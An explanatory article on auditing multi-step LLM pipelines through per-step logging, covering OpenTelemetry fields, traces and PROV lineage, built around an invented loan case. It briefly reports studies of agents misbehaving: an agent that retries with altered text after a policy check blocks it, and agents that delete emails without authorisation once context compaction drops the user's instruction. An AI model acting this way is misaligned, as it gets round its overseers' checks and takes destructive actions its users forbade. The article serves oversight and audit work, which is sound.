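# Auditing Multi-Step LLM Pipelines: Logging Each Step's Inputs and Outputs

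## What a multi-step pipeline is and what an audit asks of it

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are familiar examples. Many organisations now build LLMs into pipelines, which are systems that handle a request in several linked steps. For example, one step might read a document, another search a database, and another draft an answer, which a member of staff may have to approve. A run is one execution of the pipeline, from the request to the final result. Auditing a run means establishing afterwards what happened and whether it complied with the rules that applied. To make that possible, the organisation logs what each step received and what it produced.

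Logging only a pipeline's request and final answer hides too much. Each step takes the previous step's output as given, so an early mistake reaches the end as if it were established fact, and the final answer can be wrong even when it is well written and consistent. Logging only the request and answer would take fewer resources, and it may be enough for a single question to a chatbot.

### The parts of a pipeline

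The central operation is the model call, which consists of one request to a language model and the response it returns. Often an outside company, the model vendor, runs the model on its own computers, and its customer sees only the request and the response. Everything the model receives in one call is its context, which can include the developer's standing instructions, the user's question, earlier turns of a conversation, documents, and descriptions of the available tools. The model can use only this context and what it learned in training. Usually nothing carries over from one call to the next unless the surrounding software sends it again.

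That surrounding software is the harness. It is ordinary code that assembles the context, sends the request, reads the response and passes results along. It also carries out tool calls, because a model cannot query a database or send an email by itself. The model produces structured text that names a tool and the values to use, such as a credit-register lookup with a customer number. The harness reads that text, runs the lookup and puts the result into the context of the next call. In retrieval, the harness searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the context, so the model can work from this year's lending rules even if they were not in its training data. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers, treats a model with retrieval, tools and memory as the basic building block of larger systems.

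Everything that enters or leaves the model passes through the harness, so the harness is the natural place to make records. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes it as where audit evidence is "produced or lost". Evidence can be lost by accident. Many developers build on ready-made frameworks, and Anthropic warns that the extra layers can obscure the text sent to the model and the text it returns. If a team logs what its own code passed to the framework, the record may differ from what the model received.

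Pipelines also differ in what determines the order of the steps. In a fixed chain, the developer writes the order into the code. Each model call works on the output of the previous one, and the developer can put an automatic check between them. In an agent, the model's output determines the next step. The harness offers the model a set of tools, runs whichever one the response names, returns the result and repeats until the task is complete or the loop reaches a limit on the number of rounds. Developers choose agents when they cannot predict the steps, such as when a change to a program might require edits to two files or twenty. Some pipelines combine the two approaches. For example, a model call may classify a customer's message, and ordinary code then sends it down one of several fixed paths.

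An auditor can tell from the code of a fixed chain which records every run should have left, and so can notice when one is missing. The code of an agent shows only the loop and the list of tools. Two runs on the same request may take different paths, and the log may be the only record of which path a run took. If the log omits a step, little else will reveal the gap.

### A loan application in five steps

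Take an invented bank that handles applications for consumer loans with a fixed chain. In one run, things go wrong at the start.

| Step | Receives | Produces | In this run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Income extraction (model call) | The applicant's payslips | A monthly income figure | Misses a payslip and reports €1,900; the true figure is €3,100 |
| 2. Rule retrieval (search) | The details of the application | The lending rules that apply | Returns the right rules |
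| 3. Recommendation (model call) | The application, the income figure and the rules | A recommendation to grant or refuse | Recommends refusal |
| 4. Letter (model call) | The recommendation | A draft letter to the applicant | Drafts a refusal |
| 5. Approval (loan officer) | The recommendation and the draft | A decision to send the letter or not | Approves the refusal |

Step 3 may have applied the rules correctly to the income it received. The letter reads well, and the loan officer, who sees the recommendation and the draft, has no obvious reason to go back to the payslips. The application also contains the applicant's postcode, so the postcode is part of the context in step 3. Because postcode can correlate with wealth or ethnic background, the bank would want to know whether it affected the recommendation.

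The applicant, who knows what the payslips add up to, complains.

### What the auditor wants to know

An auditor investigating the complaint asks what input each step received, what output it produced, and why it produced that output.

With a complete log, the auditor can read directly what each step received and produced. The auditor opens the context of step 3, finds the €1,900, traces it back to step 1 and compares that step's output with the payslips it received. This exposes the error, and the auditor doesn't need to know how the model works internally.

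The log only partly explains why the application was refused. It shows that step 3 used a false income that came from step 1, which may be enough to correct this applicant's case. But it doesn't show how the model got from input to output within each call. The record of step 1 doesn't show why the model failed to use a payslip that was in its context. The record of step 3 shows that the postcode was in the input and could have influenced the recommendation, but not whether it did. If the model also wrote out its reasons, those are another output, which may or may not reflect what produced the recommendation.

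*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) divides the auditor's work differently, into five questions: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. The list omits "why", which seems right for a test of what records can support. The question about context covers more than the contents of a single model call. In the paper's example, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent tries again with altered text, and a person approves the second version. If the log held only the email that went out, the run would look uneventful, and the auditor could not tell whether the retry had bypassed the policy.

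Nian and colleagues allow a third verdict on compliance besides "comply" and "violate": undecidable from the record. Suppose the bank requires an officer to approve every refusal before it goes out. If the log holds the letter and the time it was sent but no approval, the auditor cannot tell whether the bank followed the rule, no matter how many other events the log contains. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test in which existing agent logs had similar gaps. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so an automatic rule checker could do little more than flag risky types of action.

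### Debugging logs, audit logs and explanations

Programmers kept logs long before language models, mainly to find faults. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) presents logging as a potential means of auditing machine-learning systems too. A developer who writes a debugging log can choose what to record, change the format at will, keep one run in a hundred and delete the files after a week. But an organisation keeps an audit log as evidence, possibly against itself, so the log needs rules on who may write, read and delete it. *When is logging sufficient?* (Olegård and Axelsson, 2024) reports a similar mismatch in the investigation of cyberattacks, where conventional logs hold too little information or too much and investigators have trouble matching entries with one another, and proposes a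 remedy that borrows from bookkeeping.

The distinction was already clear in the US National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems* (1987), written for computers holding classified or other sensitive information. It requires each entry to record the date and time, the type of event, whether the event succeeded, and on whose behalf the program was acting. The system must also log administrators' own actions, let only audit staff read the trail, and protect it from unauthorised changes. The guide advises against recording unrecognised login names, because a user may have typed a password in the wrong field.

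Many teams now watch their pipelines with observability tools, which collect and display the events of each run. These make good debugging logs, but Nian and colleagues argue that they fall short as audit logs where they leave out approvals, the identity of callers or protection against alteration. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) notes that a reviewer who can see every event still has to work out which ones matter for a particular conclusion. According to *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026), the systems that run models, those that apply rules and those that monitor infrastructure each write their own logs, and no single format captures how a decision came about. At the bank, the €1,900 might be recorded in one system and the officer's approval in another.

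An explanation, unlike a log, is an account of why something happened or why it was justified, and somebody has to construct it from the log and any other available evidence. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) borrows the legal scholar Jennifer Cobbe's distinction between how a decision was made and the reasons for it. "The system read the payslips, looked up the rules and recommended refusal" describes how the decision was made. "The rules do not allow a loan of this size on this income" gives a reason. People can compose reasons after the event, and Brandes argues that a reader cannot tell a record written later, even an accurate one, from a rationalisation. That is a strong argument for making the record during the run, but a record made then can still contain false information. The bank's log accurately records that step 1 reported €1,900, although the applicant earns €3,100.

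### From ledgers and flight recorders to language models

The audit trail comes from accounting, where an auditor traces a figure in the accounts back to its invoice, or an invoice forward to the accounts. Computing adopted the idea almost unchanged. *Security Audit Trail*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, draws on a 1980s Defense Department standard and describes records for tracing "from original transactions forward to related records and reports" and back. The bank's auditor traces the link between the €1,900 and the payslips in the same way.

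Aviation contributed the flight recorder, which automatically stores thousands of measurements, typically for the last 17 to 25 hours, and overwrites the oldest. Unlike an accounting trail, it is meant to help people learn from accidents. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) explains that investigators seek to learn what happened, why, and what to change. In aviation, nobody may use the information from a major accident investigation to punish individuals or pursue legal claims. An organisation that logs its language models usually wants both to learn from failures and to hold people to account, but staff may speak less freely about a mistake when the same log serves both purposes.

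*The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposed a flight recorder for robots that would continuously store sensor readings and relevant internal data. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022), by the same two researchers and others, presents a draft open standard for such a device. *Robot Accident Investigation* illustrates with a fictional case how an investigator might use one. An elderly woman falls at home and her assistance robot fails to raise the alarm. The black box data show that the robot kept losing its connection to the home's central hub and that its sensors were giving bad readings. Only an interview with the cleaner, who wiped the robot down with disinfectant every week, suggests what had damaged the sensors.

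*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) argued that an ethical black box would let an investigator discover "exactly why" a robot had made a wrong decision, because it would record the successive internal states of the robot's ethical reasoning module. That was a reasonable hope for a robot with such a module, but a log of a language model's contexts and responses contains no internal states.

*Outlining Traceability* (Kroll, 2021) looks beyond single incidents to a system's whole history. Traceability here covers how the system worked and how and why its makers built it, and it connects those records to governance goals. For the bank, this would include who chose the model that reads payslips and whether anyone had tested it on applicants with several payslips.

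*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) turned this into a design for language models. It defines an audit trail as a chronological, tamper-evident record (one where later changes leave a detectable trace) of the events and governance decisions in a model's life. The trail should cover every stage from the training data to monitoring in use, including handovers between organisations. Each entry has a time and a place in the sequence, and auditors can search the entries. Approvals and waivers go into the same trail as the technical events, along with who gave them, for what scope and on what grounds, so that investigators don't have to search old emails for them.

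The design has three layers. In the capture layer, small pieces of code inside the training and deployment software report events as they occur, and people enter their approvals through a separate tool. The storage layer only adds entries. The use layer lets auditors verify the trail, filter it and export parts of it. Ojewale and colleagues built a small working version in Python, which shows that the parts work together. They have not yet studied how auditors would use it.

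In one of their scenarios, which is close to the loan case, a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards a mortgage that turns out to be unsuitable. With the trail, investigators can look up which version of the model was live, which instructions and settings applied, and who had approved them. But Ojewale and colleagues write that the trail offers "chronological and structural traceability but not causal explanation", so investigators must still analyse other logs and interview staff to learn why this customer got this advice.

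Nian and colleagues object that this trail covers the model's lifecycle, from training to monitoring, and misses the tool calls, retries and approvals inside a run. The objection is largely fair. The design does log some data about each request and response, but the paper describing it acknowledges that systems with several components need further work. In the refused applicant's case, the trail would show which model read the payslips that day and who had approved it for the job, but it would hold at most a pointer to the €1,900 figure. The auditor needs a record of the individual model call to find the figure itself and the payslips behind it.

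## What to record at each model call

A record of a model call should let an auditor see, months later, exactly what text the model received, what it returned and what the harness did with the reply. The short example record below, for step 3 of the loan application, includes hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from longer texts that the bank stores elsewhere. A text's hash changes if the text changes.

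```json
{
  "run": "loan-0417",
  "step": "3 recommendation",
  "started": "2026-11-03T10:42:07.310Z",
  "ended": "2026-11-03T10:42:41.902Z",
  "service": "loan-pipeline 4.2",
  "on_behalf_of": "loan officer 2281",
  "model_requested": "vendor-large",
  "model_responded": "vendor-large-2026-09-14",
  "settings": { "temperature": 0, "max_output_tokens": 400 },
  "system_instructions": "hash 9c1f...",
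  "context": [
    { "source": "application form", "text": "hash 41d0..." },
    { "source": "step 1", "text": "Monthly income: EUR 1,900" },
    { "source": "step 2, lending rules", "text": "hash 5a88..." }
  ],
  "tools_offered": [],
  "tool_calls": [],
  "attempts": [
    { "number": 1, "result": "timeout after 30 s" },
    { "number": 2, "result": "ok", "stop_reason": "finished" }
  ],
  "raw_output": "{\"recommendation\": \"refuse\", \"ground\": \"income too low\"}",
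  "output_schema": "recommendation-v3",
  "parsed_output": { "recommendation": "refuse", "ground": "income too low" },
  "approval": "none at this step"
}
```

Each field answers a question that an auditor is likely to ask.

| Field | Question |
|---|---|
| Exact context | What information did the model have to work from? |
| System instructions | What had the developer told it to do? |
| Tool definitions | Which actions could it have requested? |
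| Sampling settings | How much could the answer vary, and could a limit have cut it short? |
| Requested and responding model | Which version produced the answer? |
| Raw output | What text came back? |
| Parsed output and schema | What did the harness take from that text and pass on? |
| Tool arguments and results | What did the pipeline do outside the model, and what did it get back? |
| Errors and retries | Did earlier attempts fail, and did the request change between them? |
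| Timestamps | When did the call happen, and which rules and software versions applied then? |
| Person or service | Who made the call, and for whom? |
| Approvals | Who or what allowed the action, and on the basis of what? |

### What went into the call

The record should hold the text as the harness sent it, in the same order and with the template's blanks filled in. A template is the fixed wording, with blanks for the details of a case. Step 3 uses the same template for every applicant, so logging only the template would show how the bank words its question but not the €1,900.

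Retrieved documents need the same treatment. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for such records, has a field for them but specifies only an identifier and a relevance score for each document. If the bank later revises its lending rules and keeps the same identifier, the identifier in the log will refer to text the model never received.

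An exact copy of the request may not contain the model's full context. Some vendors keep the conversation on their own servers, so the harness may send only the newest message and a conversation ID. The harness then has to keep its own record of the earlier turns.

System instructions are often sent in a separate part of the request, so a log of the messages alone will leave them out. At the bank, these instructions would show whether anyone had told the model to disregard the postcode. Tool definitions help explain what an agent did not do. If an agent recommended a loan without consulting the credit register, the auditor will want to know whether the harness offered that tool and how the tool was described.

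A model writes its answer in tokens, pieces of text that average about four characters in English, and sampling settings control how it picks each token from a set of likely candidates. A higher temperature makes it pick unlikely candidates more often, while reusing a seed makes it more likely to repeat the same answer. A token limit can cut the answer off mid-sentence, and the stop reason in the response shows whether that happened.

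The log needs separate fields for the model requested and the model that answered, because the name in the request is often only an alias. In Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools*, for example, an application requests gpt-4o and gets its answer from gpt-4o-2024-08-06. If the vendor moves the alias to a newer version, the model changes even though the bank's code doesn't. The model can also change within a single request, and Anthropic documents a log field for cases where its servers retried a refused request on a different model. A new version of the harness can change the context while the model stays the same. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* includes a field for the agent's version, which can be used to record the harness version.

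### What came out and who approved it

The harness usually parses the raw output into structured data, which can lose information. Suppose the model in step 3 had answered that the income looked low for the job on the form and that someone should check it. If the schema, which defines the fields and values the harness accepts, allowed only "grant" and "refuse", the harness might fall back on "refuse". An auditor with only the parsed output would blame the model. With the raw output and the schema, the auditor could see the warning and why the harness dropped it. Some models also write out reasoning before they answer, but vendors may withhold that reasoning from the raw output.

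The record of a tool call needs the arguments the harness used, which can differ from those the model wrote. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a permission decision can change a tool's input before the tool runs, so the values logged with the decision may differ from those logged with the result. Failed calls also need records. Anthropic's documentation describes an optional log of tool output that covers only calls that return normally. A separate event records each failure but includes the full error message only if an administrator has turned that detail on.

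Each retry should have its own log entry because the harness may change the request between attempts. Claude Code can log the body of every attempt and gives each one an ID, and the record of a successful response includes the ID of the attempt that produced it. Without such an ID, an auditor could match a response to the wrong version of the request. A log that records only errors would miss refusals, because a Claude model's refusal arrives as a technically successful response.

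The identity field can be misleading when one pipeline serves many people. Anthropic warns developers that its identity fields come from the credential used to call the model, which here belongs to the service. The developer has to add the end user's identity to each request. Without it, the bank's log would attribute every recommendation to "loan-pipeline".

Approval logs can mislead in a similar way. Claude Code logs whether a person, a setting or a piece of custom code allowed each tool call. If a user chooses "Yes, and don't ask again" in an interactive session, the log attributes that decision to the user, but it attributes later calls allowed by the same rule to "config", a label that also covers company policy and automatic classifiers. An auditor looking at one of those later calls would have to search earlier records to find the person who approved the rule. The record of the loan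 officer's approval in step 5 should also include a hash of the letter on the screen, so that an auditor can tell which draft the officer approved.

### Where to capture the record

Developers can capture these fields in three main places, and each gives a different view of the run.

| Capture point | Can record | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Library instrumentation: add-on code that hooks into a vendor's client library or an agent framework | Requests, responses, settings and timing for the calls it covers | Calls by other routes, tools that the application runs itself, most approvals |
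| Gateway: a server between the application and the model vendor | Every request and response that passes through, from all teams, with the model that served it | Local searches and tools, parsing, approvals, calls that bypass it |
| Harness | The assembled context, parsing, tool runs, retries and approvals | Rerouting after the request leaves, and anything its developers forgot to log |

Library instrumentation takes the least work to switch on. According to Greptime, it takes one line of code for OpenAI's Python library. But to write and maintain the instrumentation for each framework, engineers must find places to hook in, match the framework's operations to standard field names, test the result and keep up with changes. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes a trial in which AI agents do much of this work and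 engineers review the plan and the code.

A gateway is useful for audits because the team that built the pipeline doesn't have to control it. But it handles only the traffic that reaches it. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, concedes that a gateway is not "a complete agent trace", because it has no record of planning, retrieval and tool work inside the application. The concession is more convincing because Wang was writing for TrueFoundry, a company that sells a gateway. In the loan run, the gateway would log the three model calls but not the search for lending rules or the officer's approval.

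The harness can record all five steps, which makes it the best place for the main record. But the record then depends on the software being audited, which can lose records without anyone noticing. For example, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents sends out logs and traces every five seconds by default, so unsent records are lost if the process is killed between sends. If the receiving server is unreachable, the agent keeps running and the toolkit drops the data without an error message, unless the developer has enabled such messages.

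A bank could therefore keep its main record in the harness and use the gateway as a check. If the gateway counts three successful model calls for a run and the harness logged two, the harness log is missing a call. Vendors are also becoming a source of records. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic began a public beta that exports traces from its platform to customers' monitoring tools. The vendor can record which requests reached it, but not what the bank did with the answers.

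### OpenTelemetry's conventions and their defaults

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines a common format for telemetry, the data that programs emit about their own behavior. It records each operation as a span, with a start time, an end time and named attributes, and groups the spans of one run into a trace. Its semantic conventions set standard names and meanings for the attributes, so that tools from different companies can read the same record. A working group has been writing conventions for generative AI since April 2024.

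OpenTelemetry gives every attribute a requirement level. In the April 2026 text, the levels for model calls, tool calls and searches included these:

| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| Required | Type of operation; for a model call, also the vendor's name |
| Required under a condition | Requested model, seed, conversation ID, type of error |
| Recommended | Responding model, temperature, token limit, stop reason, token counts |
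| Opt-in | System instructions, input and output messages, tool definitions, tool arguments and results, search queries, retrieved documents |

All the fields that carry content are in the last row. A default installation at the bank would record which model step 3 called, when it called it, how many tokens it used and that it finished normally. It would not record the €1,900 or the word "refuse". An auditor investigating the applicant's complaint could find the right span, but it would contain nothing to compare with the payslips.

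OpenTelemetry's reasons for this default are sound. Prompts and answers are often large and sensitive, storage costs money, and the people who monitor a system's performance may have no right to read customers' data. An older version, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, allowed software to capture prompts and answers as long as users could turn the capture off. Under the April 2026 text, software can capture them only if users turn the capture on.

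Commercial products have adopted the same default. According to OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, the Copilot assistant in the VS Code editor exports only metadata such as model names, token counts and durations until someone changes a setting. Anthropic's Cowork, an agent for office work, leaves prompts, answers and tool inputs out of its exported events unless an administrator turns on content capture. These defaults suit engineers who monitor speed and cost, but an organisation that needs an audit log has to change them before the first run it may have to explain, because it can't recover the missing text afterwards.

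OpenTelemetry describes three ways to handle content: leave it out, put it on the span, or store it elsewhere and put a reference on the span. For production systems with large volumes or sensitive data, it recommends external storage, which lets the organisation set separate access rules for the text. That fits an audit log well, but the standard doesn't yet define a common way to record the references. The April 2026 text only contains a note to document one, so one company's tool may not be able to follow another's references.

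The conventions as a whole are also still changing. By August 2026 OpenTelemetry had moved them from its main collection to a separate repository, where they can develop at their own pace. *Moved*, the notice that replaced the old page, states that OpenTelemetry no longer maintains the text there. Wang found that on 21 August 2026 the new repository was still labeled "Development" and had no official release.

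Changes to OpenTelemetry's conventions are a problem for an archive that must stay readable for years. Version 1.37 replaced the separate event for each message in a conversation with three combined fields, and it renamed the field for the vendor. OpenTelemetry also told the makers of existing instrumentation not to switch their default output to the new format, so that dashboards would keep working. Two pipelines in the same bank can therefore use different names for the same thing. Greptime considers the core ideas settled enough to build on, and Wang advises teams to treat the fields they emit as a versioned interface and to test them. Both views seem reasonable for monitoring. For an audit log, the bank should also write the version of the conventions into each record and keep a copy of that version's definitions.

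### Storing each piece of text once

Content capture can use a surprising amount of storage when every call resends the history. Take an agent run of 40 calls in which each call adds 2,000 tokens and resends everything before it. The first context holds 2,000 tokens, the second 4,000 and the last 80,000. If the harness copies every context in full, it stores

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 2,000 × 820 = 1,640,000 tokens.

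Only 80,000 of those tokens are distinct, so the log holds about 20 times as much text as necessary. For *n* calls, full copies take (*n* + 1)/2 times the space of the distinct text, so the waste grows with the length of the run.

The alternative is to split the context into segments, such as one message or one document each, and store each distinct segment once under its hash. The record of a call then holds an ordered list of hashes. To rebuild the context of call 30, the auditor's software looks up its 30 segments and joins them in order. At four bytes per token, full copies of the run take about 6.6 megabytes, while the distinct segments take 0.32 megabytes. The lists contain 820 hashes in all, which add about 0.03 megabytes at 32 bytes each, a common hash size. At 10,000 such runs a day, full copies take roughly 66 gigabytes, while the segments and hash lists together take 3.5 gigabytes.

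The loan pipeline has no long history to resend, but thousands of applications share the same system instructions and lending rules, so the bank needs only one copy of each version. The most detailed tracing mode in Anthropic's Claude Code takes a similar approach to system instructions. It logs the text the first time a session sends each distinct version, and again after the agent condenses its history.

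Storage by reference works only if the harness hashes exactly what it sent. If the harness writes the current time into the system instructions, their hash changes at every call and it has to store them again, so developers should put changing values in separate segments. If the harness replaces a long history with a summary, later records have to list the summary instead of the messages it replaced, since the model no longer receives those messages. Storing a hash of the complete request also lets the auditor check that the rebuilt context exactly matches what the harness sent. Shared segments complicate deletion, because removing one affects every record that refers to it.

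### What truncation and trace sampling cost an auditor

Monitoring tools often save space by truncating long values. Anthropic's Claude Code cuts logged request bodies at 60 kilobytes by default, or about 15,000 tokens. The 40-call run would pass that limit at around the eighth call, and every request logged from then on would be incomplete. If the log keeps only the beginning of each request, the record of call 40 would show much the same text as the record of call 8 and would lack the newest tool results, which the agent was acting on.

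Claude Code marks such records as truncated and gives the original length, so the auditor knows that text is missing. Not every tool has to do this. OpenTelemetry allows software to shorten individual messages while preserving the structure around them, and a record shortened this way still looks well formed to any program that reads it. If the software hashed the full text before shortening it, the auditor could test whether a copy from another source is genuine. Claude Code can also write each body in full to a file and log the file's location, which avoids truncation but still makes a full copy for every call.

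Teams also save space by sampling traces, which means keeping only a fraction of all runs. A random one per cent is enough to estimate how long step 3 takes or how often it recommends refusal, but there is a 99 per cent chance that it leaves out the refused applicant's run. It can also miss a small group entirely. If the payslip error affected 50 applicants, there is about a 60 per cent chance (0.99 to the power of 50) that the sample contains none of their runs.

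More selective sampling doesn't solve this. Some systems decide whether to keep a run when it starts, before anyone can know how it will end. The attributes that OpenTelemetry recommends making available for that decision include the operation type, model and server address, none of which would single out the refused applicant. Other systems wait until a run has finished and keep it if it had errors or long delays. They would probably miss the loan run too, because every step apart from one timeout completed normally and €1,900 is a valid number. A rule that kept every refusal would catch it, but would miss a loan that the bank granted based on an income figure that was too high.

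Sampling also makes the remaining records weaker evidence. If a log drops spans at random, a missing approval may have been in a dropped span, so the auditor can only reach the verdict that Nian and colleagues call undecidable.

An organisation can sample its performance data and still keep the content of every call. OpenTelemetry provides for a hook, a piece of the organisation's own code that receives the instructions, inputs and outputs of each call and can upload them to external storage. Software that supports such a hook should run it whether or not the trace is kept. The hook can alter the text before anything is recorded, for instance to remove names, so the log should record which version of the hook ran and what it changed. If the only reference to the stored text is on a span that the sampling discards, the text remains in storage with no reference to it, so the bank would need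 a separate index of every call. Claude Code's file mode writes such an index, with a line for each successful response that lists the session, the model, the time and the two files holding the request and the reply.

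## How the records of separate steps are joined

An auditor who has the record of step 3 needs only shared identifiers to find the records of the other four steps, which may be in different systems. To establish that the €1,900 in step 3 came from step 1, the auditor also needs a record of how data moved between the steps, which standard traces don't contain.

### Traces as trees

OpenTelemetry's *Traces* describes three identifiers that join the spans of a run. All spans in the run carry the same trace ID. Each also has its own span ID and, except for the root span, a parent ID, which is the span ID of the operation it belongs to. The root span covers the whole run. According to OpenTelemetry's *Overview*, a trace ID consists of 16 random bytes, so two systems are very unlikely to produce the same one. The harness has to send the identifiers whenever it calls another service, or that service's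 spans will be recorded in a separate trace.

For the loan application, the identifiers give this tree:

```
loan-0417 (root)
 ├─ 1 income extraction
 ├─ 2 rule retrieval
 ├─ 3 recommendation
 │    ├─ attempt 1 (timeout)
 │    └─ attempt 2 (ok)
 ├─ 4 letter
 └─ 5 approval
```

The tree shows what called what, and the start times show the order of the steps. But the tree links steps 1 and 3 only through their parent, so it would look the same if the harness had given step 3 the income stated on the application form or a figure from another applicant's run.

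If the log holds the full text of each step, the auditor can search it for "1,900" and find the number in the output of step 1. This works for an unusual number in a run of five steps, but it fails when two steps return the same value or a later step rewords what it received.

OpenTelemetry allows each span only one parent, but a span can also link to other spans, in the same trace or a different one. Developers use links when one operation combines the results of several others, or when work waits in a queue and starts later. If the loan officer approves the letter the next morning in a separate system, a link can connect that approval to the run. A developer could also link step 3 to step 1. But links are optional, and they record only that two operations are causally related. If step 1 had extracted the employer's name as well as the income, the link would not show which of them step 3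 received.

### Lineage as a directed graph

Lineage records the path of the data itself. It forms a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows, in which one point can have several arrows in and out. The usual vocabulary comes from *PROV-DM* (2013), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard for describing where data and other things come from. In PROV, an entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a payslip, a figure or a letter. An activity takes place over a period of time and uses or generates entities, so each step of the pipeline is an activity. An agent, which can be a person, an organisation or running software, bears some responsibility for an activity. The term is therefore much broader than "AI agent".

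PROV's arrows point back in time, from a result to what it came from. In the loan run, the officer's approval used the recommendation and the draft letter. The letter step generated that draft and used the recommendation. The recommendation step generated the recommendation and used the application form, the €1,900 and the lending rules. The rule search generated the selection of rules and used the details of the application. The income step generated the €1,900 and used the payslips. The loan officer is the agent for the approval. The bank's software is the agent for the other four activities and acted on the officer's behalf. PROV calls this delegation, and under its definition the officer keeps some responsibility for what the software did.

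The auditor can now follow one path from the letter to the payslips:

```
draft letter → step 4 → recommendation → step 3 → €1,900 → step 1 → payslips
```

The bank can also follow the graph forward from the false income to find everything that depended on it. If step 1 also saved the figure to the customer's file and a credit-card application used it a month later, that application belongs in the same graph, even though it has a different trace ID.

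An arrow for use and an arrow for generation do not prove that an input affected an output. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The activity used the paint and generated a painting, but people would not normally say that the painting derived from that paint. PROV has a separate relation for derivation and does not specify how to establish it. The bank's graph can therefore include an arrow from step 3 to the form with the postcode without including a derivation arrow from the refusal to the postcode. If software automatically draws a derivation arrow between every input and every output of a model call, the graph will show derivations that the bank has not established.

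The absence of an arrow can be stronger evidence. By PROV's definition, an entity cannot affect an activity that has not begun to use it. If the harness had removed the postcode before step 3 and the lineage were complete, the auditor could rule out a direct effect of the postcode on that step, though the street name might still reveal the neighbourhood.

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adapts this vocabulary to AI agents. An AI agent becomes a kind of PROV agent, each tool run or model call becomes an activity, and prompts and responses become entities. A model call uses a prompt and a model, recorded with its name, vendor and settings, and generates a response, which the graph attributes to the agent. Ordinary steps such as a simulation or a sensor reading go into the same graph. Some agent frameworks already logged prompts and responses, but usually apart from the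 rest of the workflow, so nobody could trace how a response affected later steps.

The paper's example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. For each layer, sensors send data to a physics model, which predicts the results of several control options. A program scores the options, and an agent prompts GPT-4o to choose one. Each choice is an input to the next layer's choice, so one bad decision can affect every layer above it, and a print can have thousands of layers. With the graph, an engineer can trace a decision back to the sensor readings, retrieve the prompt and response behind it, or list the later layers it influenced.

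Souza and colleagues describe their evaluation as preliminary. They ran such queries on a workflow that imitates the printing process, because the live connection between sensors and simulation was still under development. The results show that the graph can be used to answer these questions, but not how complete it would be in daily use. In their design, one piece of code records what a tool received, and another records the prompt that the tool sent to the model. If the code in between left one of the scores out of the prompt, the graph would still show that the tool used it, and only someone who read the prompt would notice.

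### Where content changes between steps

Similar losses can occur wherever the harness moves content. Each model call may then look reasonable given its context, even though the fault is in the context the harness supplied.

An error can enter as soon as the harness selects the instruction files, tool descriptions and saved memories for a call. The response may not reveal that one of them was missing or out of date. A log can also make a rule look stronger than it was. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, by Deep Shah and Nehal Kathrotia of Google, cites a study of agents' instruction files in which 84 to 96 per cent of the security rules had no matching control in the harness. For those rules, a log of the context can show that the model received the text, but not that any software enforced it.

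Long sessions add another risk, which is that instructions can be lost when the history is summarised. When the history approaches the limit of what a model can take in, many harnesses have a model summarise it and continue from the summary, a process called compaction. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until the user said so. In all 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, a scripted message asked it to carry on but did not authorise any deletion, and the agent deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary had omitted the instruction. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13.

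An auditor who read only the later calls of such a session could find the task of deleting promotional emails but no prohibition, so the agent would appear to have done as it was told. To find the fault, the auditor needs the summary, the history it replaced, and a record that the summary was made from that history.

In wider tests, Wang and colleagues placed instructions of this kind in long chats, tool-use sessions and research tasks. The compaction methods kept 17 per cent of them on average, and more when the history was short or when the instruction came near the end. Most of the methods used open-weight models well behind today's best, and the one commercial model, GPT-5.4-mini, kept between 6.7 and 98 per cent depending on the setting. The average is therefore a poor guide to any particular product, but a bank would have to test its own summaries before assuming they were safe.

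Shah and Kathrotia suggest that rewriting the history, rather than shortening it, causes the loss. They point to programming tasks in which agents did as well when the harness replaced old tool outputs with placeholders as when it summarised them. But Wang and colleagues also tried keeping only the five most recent turns, with no rewriting, and that lost practically every instruction given at the start. The loss seems to depend on whether the user's own words survive. Wang and colleagues therefore had a small model copy the user's standing instructions into a separate list, which the harness attached to each summary. This preserved over 90 per cent of the instructions, and an auditor can also check the summary against the list.

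Some agents save facts to a memory that later runs can read. A saved fact can be accurate but lack a record of where it came from. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that saves "The user lives in Seattle" whether the user mentioned it or an outside document reported it. Only the user's own statement should allow the agent to change the address on an account.

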